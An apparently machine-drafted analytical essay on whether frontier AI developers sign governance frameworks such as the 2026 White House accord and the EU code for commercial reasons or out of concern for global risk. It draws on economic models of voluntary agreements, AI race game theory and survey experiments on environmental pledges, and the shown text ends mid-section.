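# Do Commercial Incentives or Concern for Global Risk Lead AI Developers to Join Governance Frameworks?

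## What it means to join a framework, and how motives can be told apart

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Companies that build advanced AI have signed several such pledges, codes and accords since 2023, and observers explain this in two broad ways. On the commercial account, companies profit from signing because it wins customers, calms regulators or hurts competitors. On the other account, the people who run these companies believe their products could cause harm on a very large scale, and they accept some loss of profit to make that harm less likely. Which account is right affects how far the public can rely on promises that nobody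 can enforce.

### Developers and frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can drop out of the class if its models stop improving while others advance. California's 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious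 injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

A governance framework is any shared set of rules or promises on how a technology is developed. The loosest kind is the pledge, which consists of voluntary commitments, or public promises by a company that no law requires and no authority can directly enforce. The September accord is of this kind because it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). So are the eight commitments that the Biden White House secured in 2023, eventually from 15 companies, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

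Unlike a pledge, an industry body is a standing organisation. Five days after the first seven companies made the 2023 pledge, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, as Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes pledges, the Forum and individual developers' safety frameworks as industry self-regulation, in which the participants set the standards and enforcement relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Each developer writes its own, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

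Signing a voluntary code can have legal effects. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether the signatory follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, for instance with a gap analysis that compares its own measures with the code's, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

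A treaty binds governments, which then bind companies through national law. Companies cannot sign a treaty, but they can "join" one in a looser sense by supporting it during negotiations or by changing their products before the law requires it.

### The candidate motives

*Why companies go green* (Bansal and Roth, 2000) identifies three motives for environmental action among 53 firms in Britain and Japan: competitiveness, legitimation (roughly, the wish to look acceptable to regulators and society) and ecological responsibility. AI needs a finer division, because commercial incentive covers any expected effect on profit and so includes several quite different motives.

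Sales are the most obvious motive. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model wants some assurance that the model will behave as it should, and the developer's signature on a framework may provide it. Basu reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House signing, "Safety is how trust is earned." The strength of this motive depends on the business. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that companies' different ways of making money may lead their users to demand either more or less safety (CNAS 2026). Its analysis covers chips and applications as well as models.

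Collective reputation is the public trust that all companies in an industry share, so one company's accident harms the rest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the reputation of every American nuclear operator, and a comparable AI accident could turn the public against the whole industry and bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. Each company therefore gains if the others are careful, but it also gains by free-riding, which means benefiting from the others' safety efforts without paying for its own. Companies that share a reputation thus have a reason to want a framework but also a reason to shirk once they join.

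Then there is regulatory threat, the prospect that government will impose binding rules if companies do not act. A company that joins a framework in order to prevent, delay or weaken such rules is engaged in pre-emption. (American lawyers use the same word for a federal law that overrides state laws, which is a separate matter even though companies may want both.)

A company may also support rules because they burden its rivals. Evaluations, security teams and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a small company, so a market leader may welcome standards that it already meets. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with a voluntary framework that the largest companies and the US government agreed on in August 2026. Their displeasure is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it, because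 outsiders can dislike a framework that was not designed to hurt them.

Few people can build frontier models, and some of them may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless. A company that joins a framework to hire and keep these people has a commercial motive, which is easy to mistake for concern about risk because the employees' own worry is real.

Concern for global risk is the willingness to give up profit to lower the chance of large-scale harm to others. The sacrifice matters because even a purely self-interested company wants to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it. But a company can lose no more than its own value, and the harm to others may be greater. Schuett and colleagues point out that the costs of a frontier AI accident could exceed what a developer is able to pay in compensation. Concern, as used here, covers the harm beyond what the company itself could lose.

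These motives can all operate in one decision. Etienne, in *The Impact of Regulatory Policy on Individual Behaviour*, builds a theory of compliance around the combined influence of different motives, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to be simpler than other regulated businesses. *Shifting from Soft to Hard Law* (2023), writing about corporate social responsibility, argues that organisations act on the decisions of leaders, whose personal motives interact with the organisation's needs. Within one company, a founder may sign out of fear of the technology, while the sales department sees a marketing asset and investors tolerate the signature only as long as it looks cheap. According to Basu's summary of a Reuters account, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".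 That warning may express the founders' concern, but companies also disclose risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

### Why a signature reveals little

Suppose that signing brings a company a commercial benefit *b* and costs it *c*. A company that cares only about profit signs when *b* > *c*. A company that is also concerned about risk places a value *w* on the reduction in risk from signing, so it signs when *b* + *w* > *c*. If *c* is close to zero, even a small commercial benefit is enough for both to sign, and an observer cannot tell them apart. Their decisions differ only when *b* < *c* < *b* + *w*, that is, when joining loses money and the company concerned about risk joins anyway.

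Refusals are also hard to interpret. A worried company may refuse a pledge because it expects the pledge to change nothing, which makes its *w* about zero. Outsiders also do not observe *b*, so if they underestimate what a company expects to gain from lighter regulation, they will mistake a profitable decision to join for a sacrifice.

Some AI pledges clearly require little of the companies that make them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* quotes the first round of the 2023 White House commitments as covering "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that scope included no model then on the market.

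Political scientists who study how states convince one another of their intentions have a name for the expensive alternative. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them, and applies four kinds to AI:

- Tied hands: a public promise that is embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
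- Sunk costs: money committed from the start, such as investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: payments that fall due later, such as continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: money paid up front that the sender can recover over time by behaving in a certain way, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that bad outcomes, including war, can follow when states cannot send credible signals. A company that would profit from looking worried faces a milder version of this problem. Its statements of concern are weak evidence on their own, because it would make the same statements if it were not worried.

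Most AI pledges do little more than tie hands, which is a weakness because a company that breaks its pledge suffers only if somebody notices. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that AI developers often promise to perform tasks that are complex and hard to evaluate, which makes it hard to judge how credible the promises are. The paper calls the underlying problem "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what it stands for. "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" is highly fakeable if the company designs the test, runs it and reports the result. The same statement is more informative if there is a third-party audit, in which a body the company does not control checks its conduct, because this makes faking harder.

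### Four tests

Since the signature itself carries so little information, evidence about motive has to come from the circumstances around it.

A list of which companies join a framework and which refuse can suggest a motive but rarely settles it, because the two groups also differ in size, products and customers. If companies join to protect their collective reputation, those with the most to lose from an industry-wide scandal should join first. If they join to burden rivals, market leaders should join and small competitors should object. A framework full of companies with poor safety records would point to adverse selection, in which poor performers join because membership hides their record. Partial membership can also suggest a motive. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. A company that opts out of the transparency and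 copyright chapters loses the code's help in demonstrating compliance in those areas. xAI may have objected to something other than safety rules, or it may have found the legal convenience worth having in one chapter and not in the others.

If companies join frameworks to pre-empt regulation, they should sign when binding rules look likely and lose interest when they don't. Schuett and colleagues recount that the 2023 commitments followed several congressional hearings and a White House meeting, which fits this pattern. The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company could have signed that statement whether it wanted such regulations or hoped to postpone them, and Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledge would be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Timing is hard to interpret because frightening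 events raise both the threat of regulation and sincere concern about risk. It is most informative when the threat of regulation changes for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as an election or a court ruling, and companies' behaviour changes with it.

Joining a framework burdens a company to the extent that the company must change what it does, such as by delaying a release, turning away a customer or disclosing a failure. A promise to continue existing practice adds no burden, however demanding it sounds. The same rule can therefore place very different burdens on different companies. The California legislature noted that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before it made them mandatory, so the requirement meant less change for those companies than for a newcomer.

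**What members do when the commercial reason fades or the cost rises** is probably the most telling of the four, but it takes years to observe. In the algebra above, if *b* falls to zero while *c* stays the same, the profit-seeker leaves and a sufficiently worried company stays. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and that, when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. CNAS (2025) judged that voluntary information-sharing between labs and the US government would probably be insufficient as the cost of transparency grew. Still, retreat under pressure does not prove that concern was absent. Every company leaves if *c* is large enough, and a worried developer may loosen a promise because it thinks that falling behind would give the lead to someone less careful. That reasoning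 can be sincere, but a company with no concern at all would offer it as an excuse.

### Whether motive matters

Knowing why a company joined a framework helps to predict how it will act in new conditions. A company that signed to hold off legislation will probably relax its compliance once the legislation fails. One that signed to protect its industry's reputation has good reason to prevent visible accidents but much less reason to deal with slow or hidden harm. A company that signed out of concern about global risk should be steadier in both cases, though its leaders may still have poor judgement or be wrong about which risks are serious.

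Research on compliance with ordinary law gives this some support. Sutinen and Kuperan (1999), in *A socio-economic theory of regulatory compliance*, conclude from the empirical record that the certainty and severity of punishment only partly explain why people obey rules. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, distinguishes a sense of obligation from fear of the consequences of violation, and finds that obligation matters in homebuilders' compliance with building codes. According to *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, people who regard the law as legitimate follow it even when detection is unlikely, whereas coercion secures compliance only in the short term and conveys distrust. These findings apply loosely at best to AI developers, because they concern obeying the law more than keeping a voluntary promise, and because homebuilders do not have investors who have staked billions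 on finishing first.

Many people who work on regulation think that only incentives and enforcement matter, so there is little point in asking why developers join. Their reasons are that nobody can audit a motive, that leaders leave, and that a rule that works only on well-intentioned developers fails where the public needs it most. Schuett and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers should not rely on self-regulation, because market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety and much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. They add that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology with such large effects on society, an argument that would hold even if every developer had good motives.

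As advice to a legislature, this seems right. It helps less while no enforceable rule exists, because companies then keep their promises mostly for their own reasons. Motives also matter after a law is passed. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, so they recommend starting mainly with high-level principles under close oversight. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" lets the developer decide first what counts as safe. A company that wants to achieve the principle's purpose will decide differently from one that only wants to satisfy its wording, and a regulator with limited information may take a long time to notice the difference.

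## Economic models of why a company joins

Most economic models of voluntary agreements come from the study of pollution, where companies have often promised a government to cut emissions that no law yet limits. The typical model describes a company that compares its gains from joining with the cost. A single inequality covers the main cases. A company joins if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *R* + *b* + *h* ≥ *c*

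Here *p*₀ is the probability of binding regulation if the company stays out, *p*₁ is the probability if it joins, and *R* is what regulation would cost the company. The market benefit *b* includes extra sales, easier hiring and the company's own share of any improvement in the industry's reputation. The value that the company places on reduced harm to other people is *h*, and *c* is the cost of joining. (The simpler inequality in the previous section counted lighter regulation as part of *b* and used *w* for what is now *h*.)

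Suppose regulation would cost a company 100, joining costs 15, and joining cuts the probability of regulation from 0.4 to 0.2. The expected saving is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 15, so the company joins even if *b* and *h* are both zero. We therefore cannot tell from its signature whether it is concerned about global risk.

Now suppose that an election makes regulation unlikely, with a probability of 0.1 if the company leaves and 0.05 if it stays. Membership then saves only 5 and still costs 15, so the company stays only if *b* + *h* is at least 10. A company with hospital contracts worth 12 that depend on membership would stay even with *h* at zero, so an observer can infer concern from staying only after ruling out market benefits as a sufficient reason. If the observer can show that *b* is no more than 4, for example, then *h* must be at least 6. A company with no market benefit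 and an *h* of 9 would leave, even though it cares a good deal.

When a company decides whether to stay in a framework, only the costs it can still avoid matter. If it spent 8 of the 15 on setting up a testing team and cannot recover that money, staying costs 7, and a *b* + *h* of 2 is enough. A company may therefore stay for years mainly because it has already paid most of the cost.

### Agreements under the threat of regulation

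The standard model of regulatory threat comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a polluter negotiate, and both know that the legislature may act if they fail to agree. Segerson and Miceli's earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), showed that with a single company there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The company will accept any agreement that costs less than it expects to pay if the talks fail. The regulator replaces an uncertain reduction in pollution with a certain one, and both may save on administration.

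The threat of regulation also determines how much the company promises. If regulation would cost 100 and an agreement removes the threat entirely, the company will accept terms that cost up to 40 when the probability of regulation is 0.4, but only up to 10 when it is 0.1. Segerson and Miceli found that pollution cuts generally rise with the probability of legislation and can reach the socially best level if that probability is high enough, though this isn't guaranteed. Companies therefore help to set *c* rather than taking it as fixed, and a company with no concern for harm would negotiate a vague pledge when legislation looks unlikely.

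Companies can also act before anyone negotiates with them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as pre-emption. Consumers who want stricter rules must spend time and money on politics to get them, and companies can discourage them by cleaning up voluntarily. Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20. They would campaign, for a net gain of 10. But if the industry voluntarily provides improvements worth 12, the law would add only 18, which is less than the campaign would cost. The industry avoids the strict law, and consumers gain 12 instead of 10.

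With these numbers, pre-emption benefits consumers, who get 12 without having to campaign instead of 10 after a campaign. This result depends on consumers being able to see what the industry has provided. If companies announce improvements worth 12 but deliver 3, and consumers can't tell, the campaign still doesn't happen and the public loses. AI safety promises are hard for outsiders to check, so this second case may be the relevant one.

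Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on US releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. The finding fits pre-emption, but people who join conservation groups also buy products, take jobs and manage factories, so a large membership could raise *b* and *h* as well as *p*₀. The test is better evidence that companies respond to public pressure in general than that they respond to the threat of regulation.

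All of this assumes that regulation is costly to the company, but sometimes *R* is negative, and then a company that cares only about profit will ask for binding rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases both would earn more if both invested more in safety, but neither can guarantee that it will keep a verbal agreement. A legal minimum solves this problem and also makes the product safer. In the same model, however, a weak minimum imposed on the specialist can lead the general developer to cut its own investment, making the finished product less safe than it would be with no regulation. A developer that publicly supports regulation, especially weak regulation, may therefore have a purely commercial motive.

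### Free-riding and shared reputation

The effect of joining on the probability of regulation is easy to specify in a model with one company but much harder with several, because *p*₀ − *p*₁ must be the change caused by one company's membership alone. An industry-wide pledge might cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, but if five companies have already signed, the sixth signature may make almost no difference.

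Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through a case with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit unless the firms reach that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 and keep $64. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8 and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100.

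A firm does best by staying out if it expects the other to volunteer ($100 against $96), and by volunteering if it expects the other to stay out ($84 against $64). So one firm joins and the other free-rides. In terms of the joining rule, a firm whose rival has refused can avoid a sure loss of $36 by spending $16, while a firm whose rival has already joined would spend $4 without preventing any loss. Dawson and Segerson get a similar result for larger industries. Some firms join and meet the target for everybody, but the cuts cost more in total than under the tax because the free-riders skip reductions they could have made cheaply.

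The two firms in the example are identical, so the one that joins cares no more about pollution than the one that refuses, and which one joins is arbitrary. This makes it hard to infer companies' motives from a list of signatories.

A more demanding target makes cooperation fragile. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12, a firm that volunteers alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms refusing becomes a stable outcome too. In AI, no legislature has said how much voluntary safety work would be enough to keep it from acting, so a developer can only guess whether its own signature matters.

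The economist Mancur Olson developed the general theory of free-riding. In *collective action*, an entry in an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) explains that a common interest gives nobody a sufficient reason to act on it, because each member of a group gets the benefit whether or not it contributed. If ten identical members share an interest, each receives a tenth of the benefit its own effort produces.

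Suppose each company that joins a safety programme pays 15 and improves public trust by an amount worth 36 to the industry as a whole. With six equal companies, each gets only 6 from its own membership, so none joins. All six would be better off if they all joined, because each would then receive 36 for the 15 it paid. If one company instead holds half of the industry, it gets 18 from its own membership, which is more than 15, so it joins alone. Its smaller rivals share the other 18 without paying. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

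A market leader might therefore sign first even if it cares no more than anyone else and has no wish to burden its rivals. But small companies that free-ride should be content, so the complaints Nolan reported from smaller AI labs fit better with the explanation that leaders sign to burden their rivals.

According to Olson, groups overcome free-riding in two ways. Members of a small group can bargain, because each notices what the others do and can respond. Frontier AI developers are a small group by this standard, as six companies signed the White House accord. Larger groups need "selective incentives", rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that fall only on the rest. For example, labour unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance and referrals. The EU code's easier route to proving compliance is a reward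 of this kind. In the example of six equal companies, a members-only benefit worth 9 would bring each of them in, since 6 + 9 = 15, even if they had no interest in the programme's purpose.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured the value of a shared reputation in the US chemical industry. It tracked the share prices of 735 firms after 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding the firm that had the accident. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, the drop was about 1.1 percent. After the programme started, the drop was negligible.

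So one company's accident does hurt its competitors, and a disaster makes the effect stronger. But Barnett and King found that when another firm had an accident, members of the programme were no better protected than non-members. Olson's theory predicts free-riding in this situation. Barnett and King are agnostic about whether losses of this size motivated the programme, though they think fear of larger accidents played a part. The industry could also recover its reputation without making its plants safer, by explaining itself better to local officials or by lobbying together. A company that joined to protect its reputation would be satisfied with either.

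### Long-term profit, stakeholders and insiders

None of these models depends on *h*. But economists do have a theory of companies that go beyond what profit requires. The best-known treatment, *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010), describes three reasons why a company might behave better than the law demands.

One reason to join is long-term profit. Managers who think only about the next few quarters can damage their own company, and responsible conduct may simply correct that short-sightedness. A developer that expects a careless release to ruin its business in five years has a reason to join a framework now, and that reason belongs in *b*.

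Customers, employees and investors may also be willing to pay for a company to do good on their behalf, which Bénabou and Tirole call delegated philanthropy. If worried engineers accept lower salaries to work at a careful AI lab, the saving on wages is part of the lab's *b*. The lab loses this saving if the engineers change their minds or a rival offers them enough to leave.

*h* enters the rule only when directors or managers pursue their own values at the expense of profit. Milton Friedman objected that such managers are being generous with other people's money, which suggests that a large *h* should be more common where founders control the votes or a non-profit body controls the company, and that *h* should shrink as outside investors gain power. A founder's *h* of 10 has little effect on the inequality if the board can overrule the founder.

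Even when a company gives up profit to join a framework, concern about global risk may not be the reason. Bénabou and Tirole stress that people do good partly to look good, to others and to themselves. A chief executive might sign a costly pledge for the invitations and admiration it brings, without any particular wish to reduce harm. One way to distinguish these motives is to check whether the company also bears costs that nobody is likely to hear about, but outsiders have trouble observing such costs.

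### Safety commitments in an AI race

Much of what a frontier developer gives up by making a safety commitment may be time. The Anh Han and colleagues have modelled this since 2019. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes developers racing for supremacy in some area of AI, who can follow safety precautions or go faster by ignoring them. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds incentives to the race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) adds promises to act safely.

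In the main example, two developers compete for a prize of 10,000, and the race takes about 100 rounds at the safe speed. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast. If both finish together, they split the prize. But unsafe work may end in a disaster, and the developer responsible then loses all its gains. The developers also share an income of 4 per round from products along the way, and safety costs 1 per round, but these amounts hardly matter because the prize averages 100 per round.

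If the probability of disaster is 0.6, an unsafe developer keeps its winnings 40 percent of the time. Leaving out the small amounts, the developer named in each row can then expect to earn per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Unsafe work pays a developer more whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both worked safely. Han and colleagues model which behaviour spreads when developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. At this speed, if the probability of disaster is between about 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work becomes dominant even though mutual safety would pay more. Above that range developers choose safety on their own, while below it both do better in the faster, unsafe race. As the number of competitors grows, the range in which developers choose safety without intervention shrinks and eventually disappears.

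These payoffs include only the developers' own gains and losses. A disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings but doesn't harm the public, so the model has no *h*. Han and colleagues describe unsafe development in the low-risk zone as socially beneficial and warn against over-regulating it. That conclusion would apply to far fewer cases if the model included harm to bystanders, which frontier AI frameworks are meant to prevent.

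Next, the researchers let developers agree to work safely before the race begins. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer may sign and comply, sign and cheat, refuse and race, or refuse and work safely anyway. It may also sign, comply and punish a cheat by slowing it down, though this slows the punisher somewhat too. Developers that sign and intend to comply will race against any that refuse.

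This last feature removes the advantage of refusing. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a developer that refuses races against another unsafe developer and earns 30, while two honest signatories earn 50 each. But a developer that signs and then cheats earns 60 and leaves its honest partner with nothing, so without punishment a self-interested developer has no reason to keep its word. Han and colleagues conclude that sanctions are essential.

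The sanctions also have to be efficient, meaning that they slow the cheat more than the punisher. In one version, punishment lowers the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The honest developer then pulls ahead, and commitments survive at the lower end of the dilemma zone, where they are most needed. In another version, the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat and comes to a standstill, and cheats can persist in the population. Punishment by an outside institution, such as a government body, gives results similar to efficient punishment by the other developer.

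The developers in this model care only about their own payoff, yet they keep their promises when cheating is punished. Complying with an enforced commitment is therefore no evidence of concern for global risk, while complying with an unenforced one is better evidence, provided that the company did not expect an informal penalty. Han and colleagues mention damage to a cheat's public reputation as one such penalty, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) examines whether press coverage could impose one.

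Two models from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about whether developers could slow down without an authority to punish them for racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers pace their work so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while the level of capability that society can safely handle rises at a steady rate. It shows that the firms may hold back because each knows that speeding up would start a race that hurts both. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, and that the White House accord, which has no terms on speed, would not slow the race. It adds that if audits made safety research more productive,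 developers would race faster because the risk was lower, cancelling 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

The cooperation described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works only if each firm notices fairly quickly when the other accelerates. Two firms that publish their progress might manage this, but it would be harder for six companies that keep their strongest models secret. That is a reason to give the pessimistic result more weight for now.

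Such predictions also depend heavily on how much of the risk falls on the developer that takes it. The evolutionary model in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) predicts unsafe choices 99.2 percent of the time when this private risk is low, 98.0 percent when it is medium and 1.9 percent when it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar model, in which some players base their choices on their rival's earlier moves, and finds that early aggressive moves and competitive pressure can sustain unsafe behaviour.

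The most questionable assumption may be that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, when shared testing platforms or agreements to share extraordinary profits could favour cooperation. In the example above, if a safe developer that finished late still kept a third of the prize, a reckless winner could expect about 40 per round instead of 60. That is less than the 50 it would earn if both were safe, so even a purely self-interested company would have no reason to break its promise to a partner that kept its own.

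## Experiments on voluntary pledges

Pre-emption can motivate a company to join a framework only if joining makes binding rules less likely (*p*₁ below *p*₀ in the joining rule). Researchers can test part of this by telling some randomly chosen people about a company's promise, telling others nothing, and comparing how much regulation the two groups want. Almost all such experiments concern the environment.

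### Whether pledges reduce support for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) is the best-known test of whether voluntary programmes weaken demand for government regulation. The researchers ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists. Participants learned about programmes in which companies voluntarily restrained themselves, and the researchers measured whether they still wanted stricter government rules. In one case, the strict rule was a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less willing to seek tough regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

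The voluntary step could therefore be small as long as every company took it. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, points out that the cheapest strategy for an industry is then a shallow promise that all its members make together. If five of six companies have signed and public demand for regulation falls only when all six have, the sixth company's decision matters a great deal, and the other five have a commercial reason to press it to join.

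A later attempt to reproduce the result mostly failed. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to represent the US population. In the first study, only some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. The pledges made the company look more moral and credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for laws requiring deposits on bottles. They also did not make the company better at persuading people for or against such laws.

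In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that topic. They described Walmart's voluntary efforts, added an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave every participant some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. They also repeated the earlier experiment on action by a whole industry, this time comparing each participant's answers before and after. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

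Two opposing reactions may explain why the total effect was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and this belief was associated with lower support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, which can make a law seem feasible, and this belief was associated with higher support.

Other experiments also give conflicting results on whether voluntary action by companies raises or lowers public support for regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, depending on the respondent's politics. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce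 public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people in Switzerland around a national referendum on how Swiss companies behave in other countries. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Information about corporate self-regulation lowered that support, but the drop was substantial only when the voluntary initiative was credible.

Most of these studies measure what people say in a survey, which costs them nothing. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also measured political donations, in an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Offering people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their support for climate regulation and may have raised it slightly. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The experiment tested the same worry, that a private remedy makes people lose interest in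 a public one, though it concerned people's own investments rather than companies' promises.

On balance, a pledge by a single company probably does little to reduce public demand for regulation, and a pledge by a whole industry may reduce it a little. A small effect can still make a cheap pledge worthwhile. Take the earlier example in which regulation would cost a company 100, and suppose that a 2-point fall in public support lowers the probability of regulation by 2 percentage points. The company saves 2 on average, so a pledge that costs 15 is a bad investment and a pledge that costs 1 is a good one. (The assumed link between support and probability is a guess. Two points could decide a close referendum and make no difference to a bill that party leaders have already agreed to drop.)

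Companies also need to convince legislators, their staff and activists more than ordinary citizens. Legislators and their staff write the laws, and activists keep campaigning on an issue after most voters have forgotten it. Kim and colleagues say that their studies reveal little about whether voluntary efforts give companies more credibility with regulators or draw activists away from campaigning for laws. The failed replication with the public therefore doesn't undermine the evidence from Malhotra and colleagues on those two groups, though that evidence also needs to be replicated. And an official answering a survey question about insecticides is under much less pressure than one voting on a bill while lobbyists and constituents watch.

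These experiments can't show why a particular company signed a pledge. Malhotra and colleagues showed that companies could benefit from pre-empting regulation, which makes pre-emption a plausible motive, but a company might have signed for another reason and enjoyed lighter regulation as a side effect. The weak results of Kim and colleagues don't rule out this motive either, because an executive may believe that pledges hold off regulation even if they don't.

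### What happens when people doubt a pledge

Companies would have a good reason to avoid making hollow promises if the public responded by demanding stricter laws. Kolcava tested whether people respond this way in an experiment with 2,112 Swiss adults. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary efforts by retailers to cut plastic waste, or by car importers to sell more electric cars. A third read the same claims followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of exaggerating their environmental record (greenwashing).

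People believed the accusation. They rated the companies' efforts 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the group that read the neutral text did, and were more inclined to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' economic interest. Yet their support for mandatory reporting and direct regulation did not differ significantly from the neutral group's. A company that makes a shallow promise thus seems to run little risk of prompting public demands for a law, even if a journalist exposes the promise.

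The effects differed by political camp. Respondents on the left and those most concerned about the environment tended to want less government intervention after reading about the companies' voluntary efforts, and the greenwashing accusation at most returned their support to its original level. On the right, the accusation tended to raise support. These subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the main result, but they suggest that a pledge may reduce support for a law most among the people who would otherwise campaign for it. In the pre-emption model of Maxwell and colleagues, those are the people companies need to discourage.

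People distinguish between stronger and weaker voluntary schemes when they can compare them. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) showed 1,941 Swiss citizens five pairs of policies for reducing pesticide use or investment in fossil fuels. The features of each policy varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. A feature that made no difference would appear in the chosen policy half the time.

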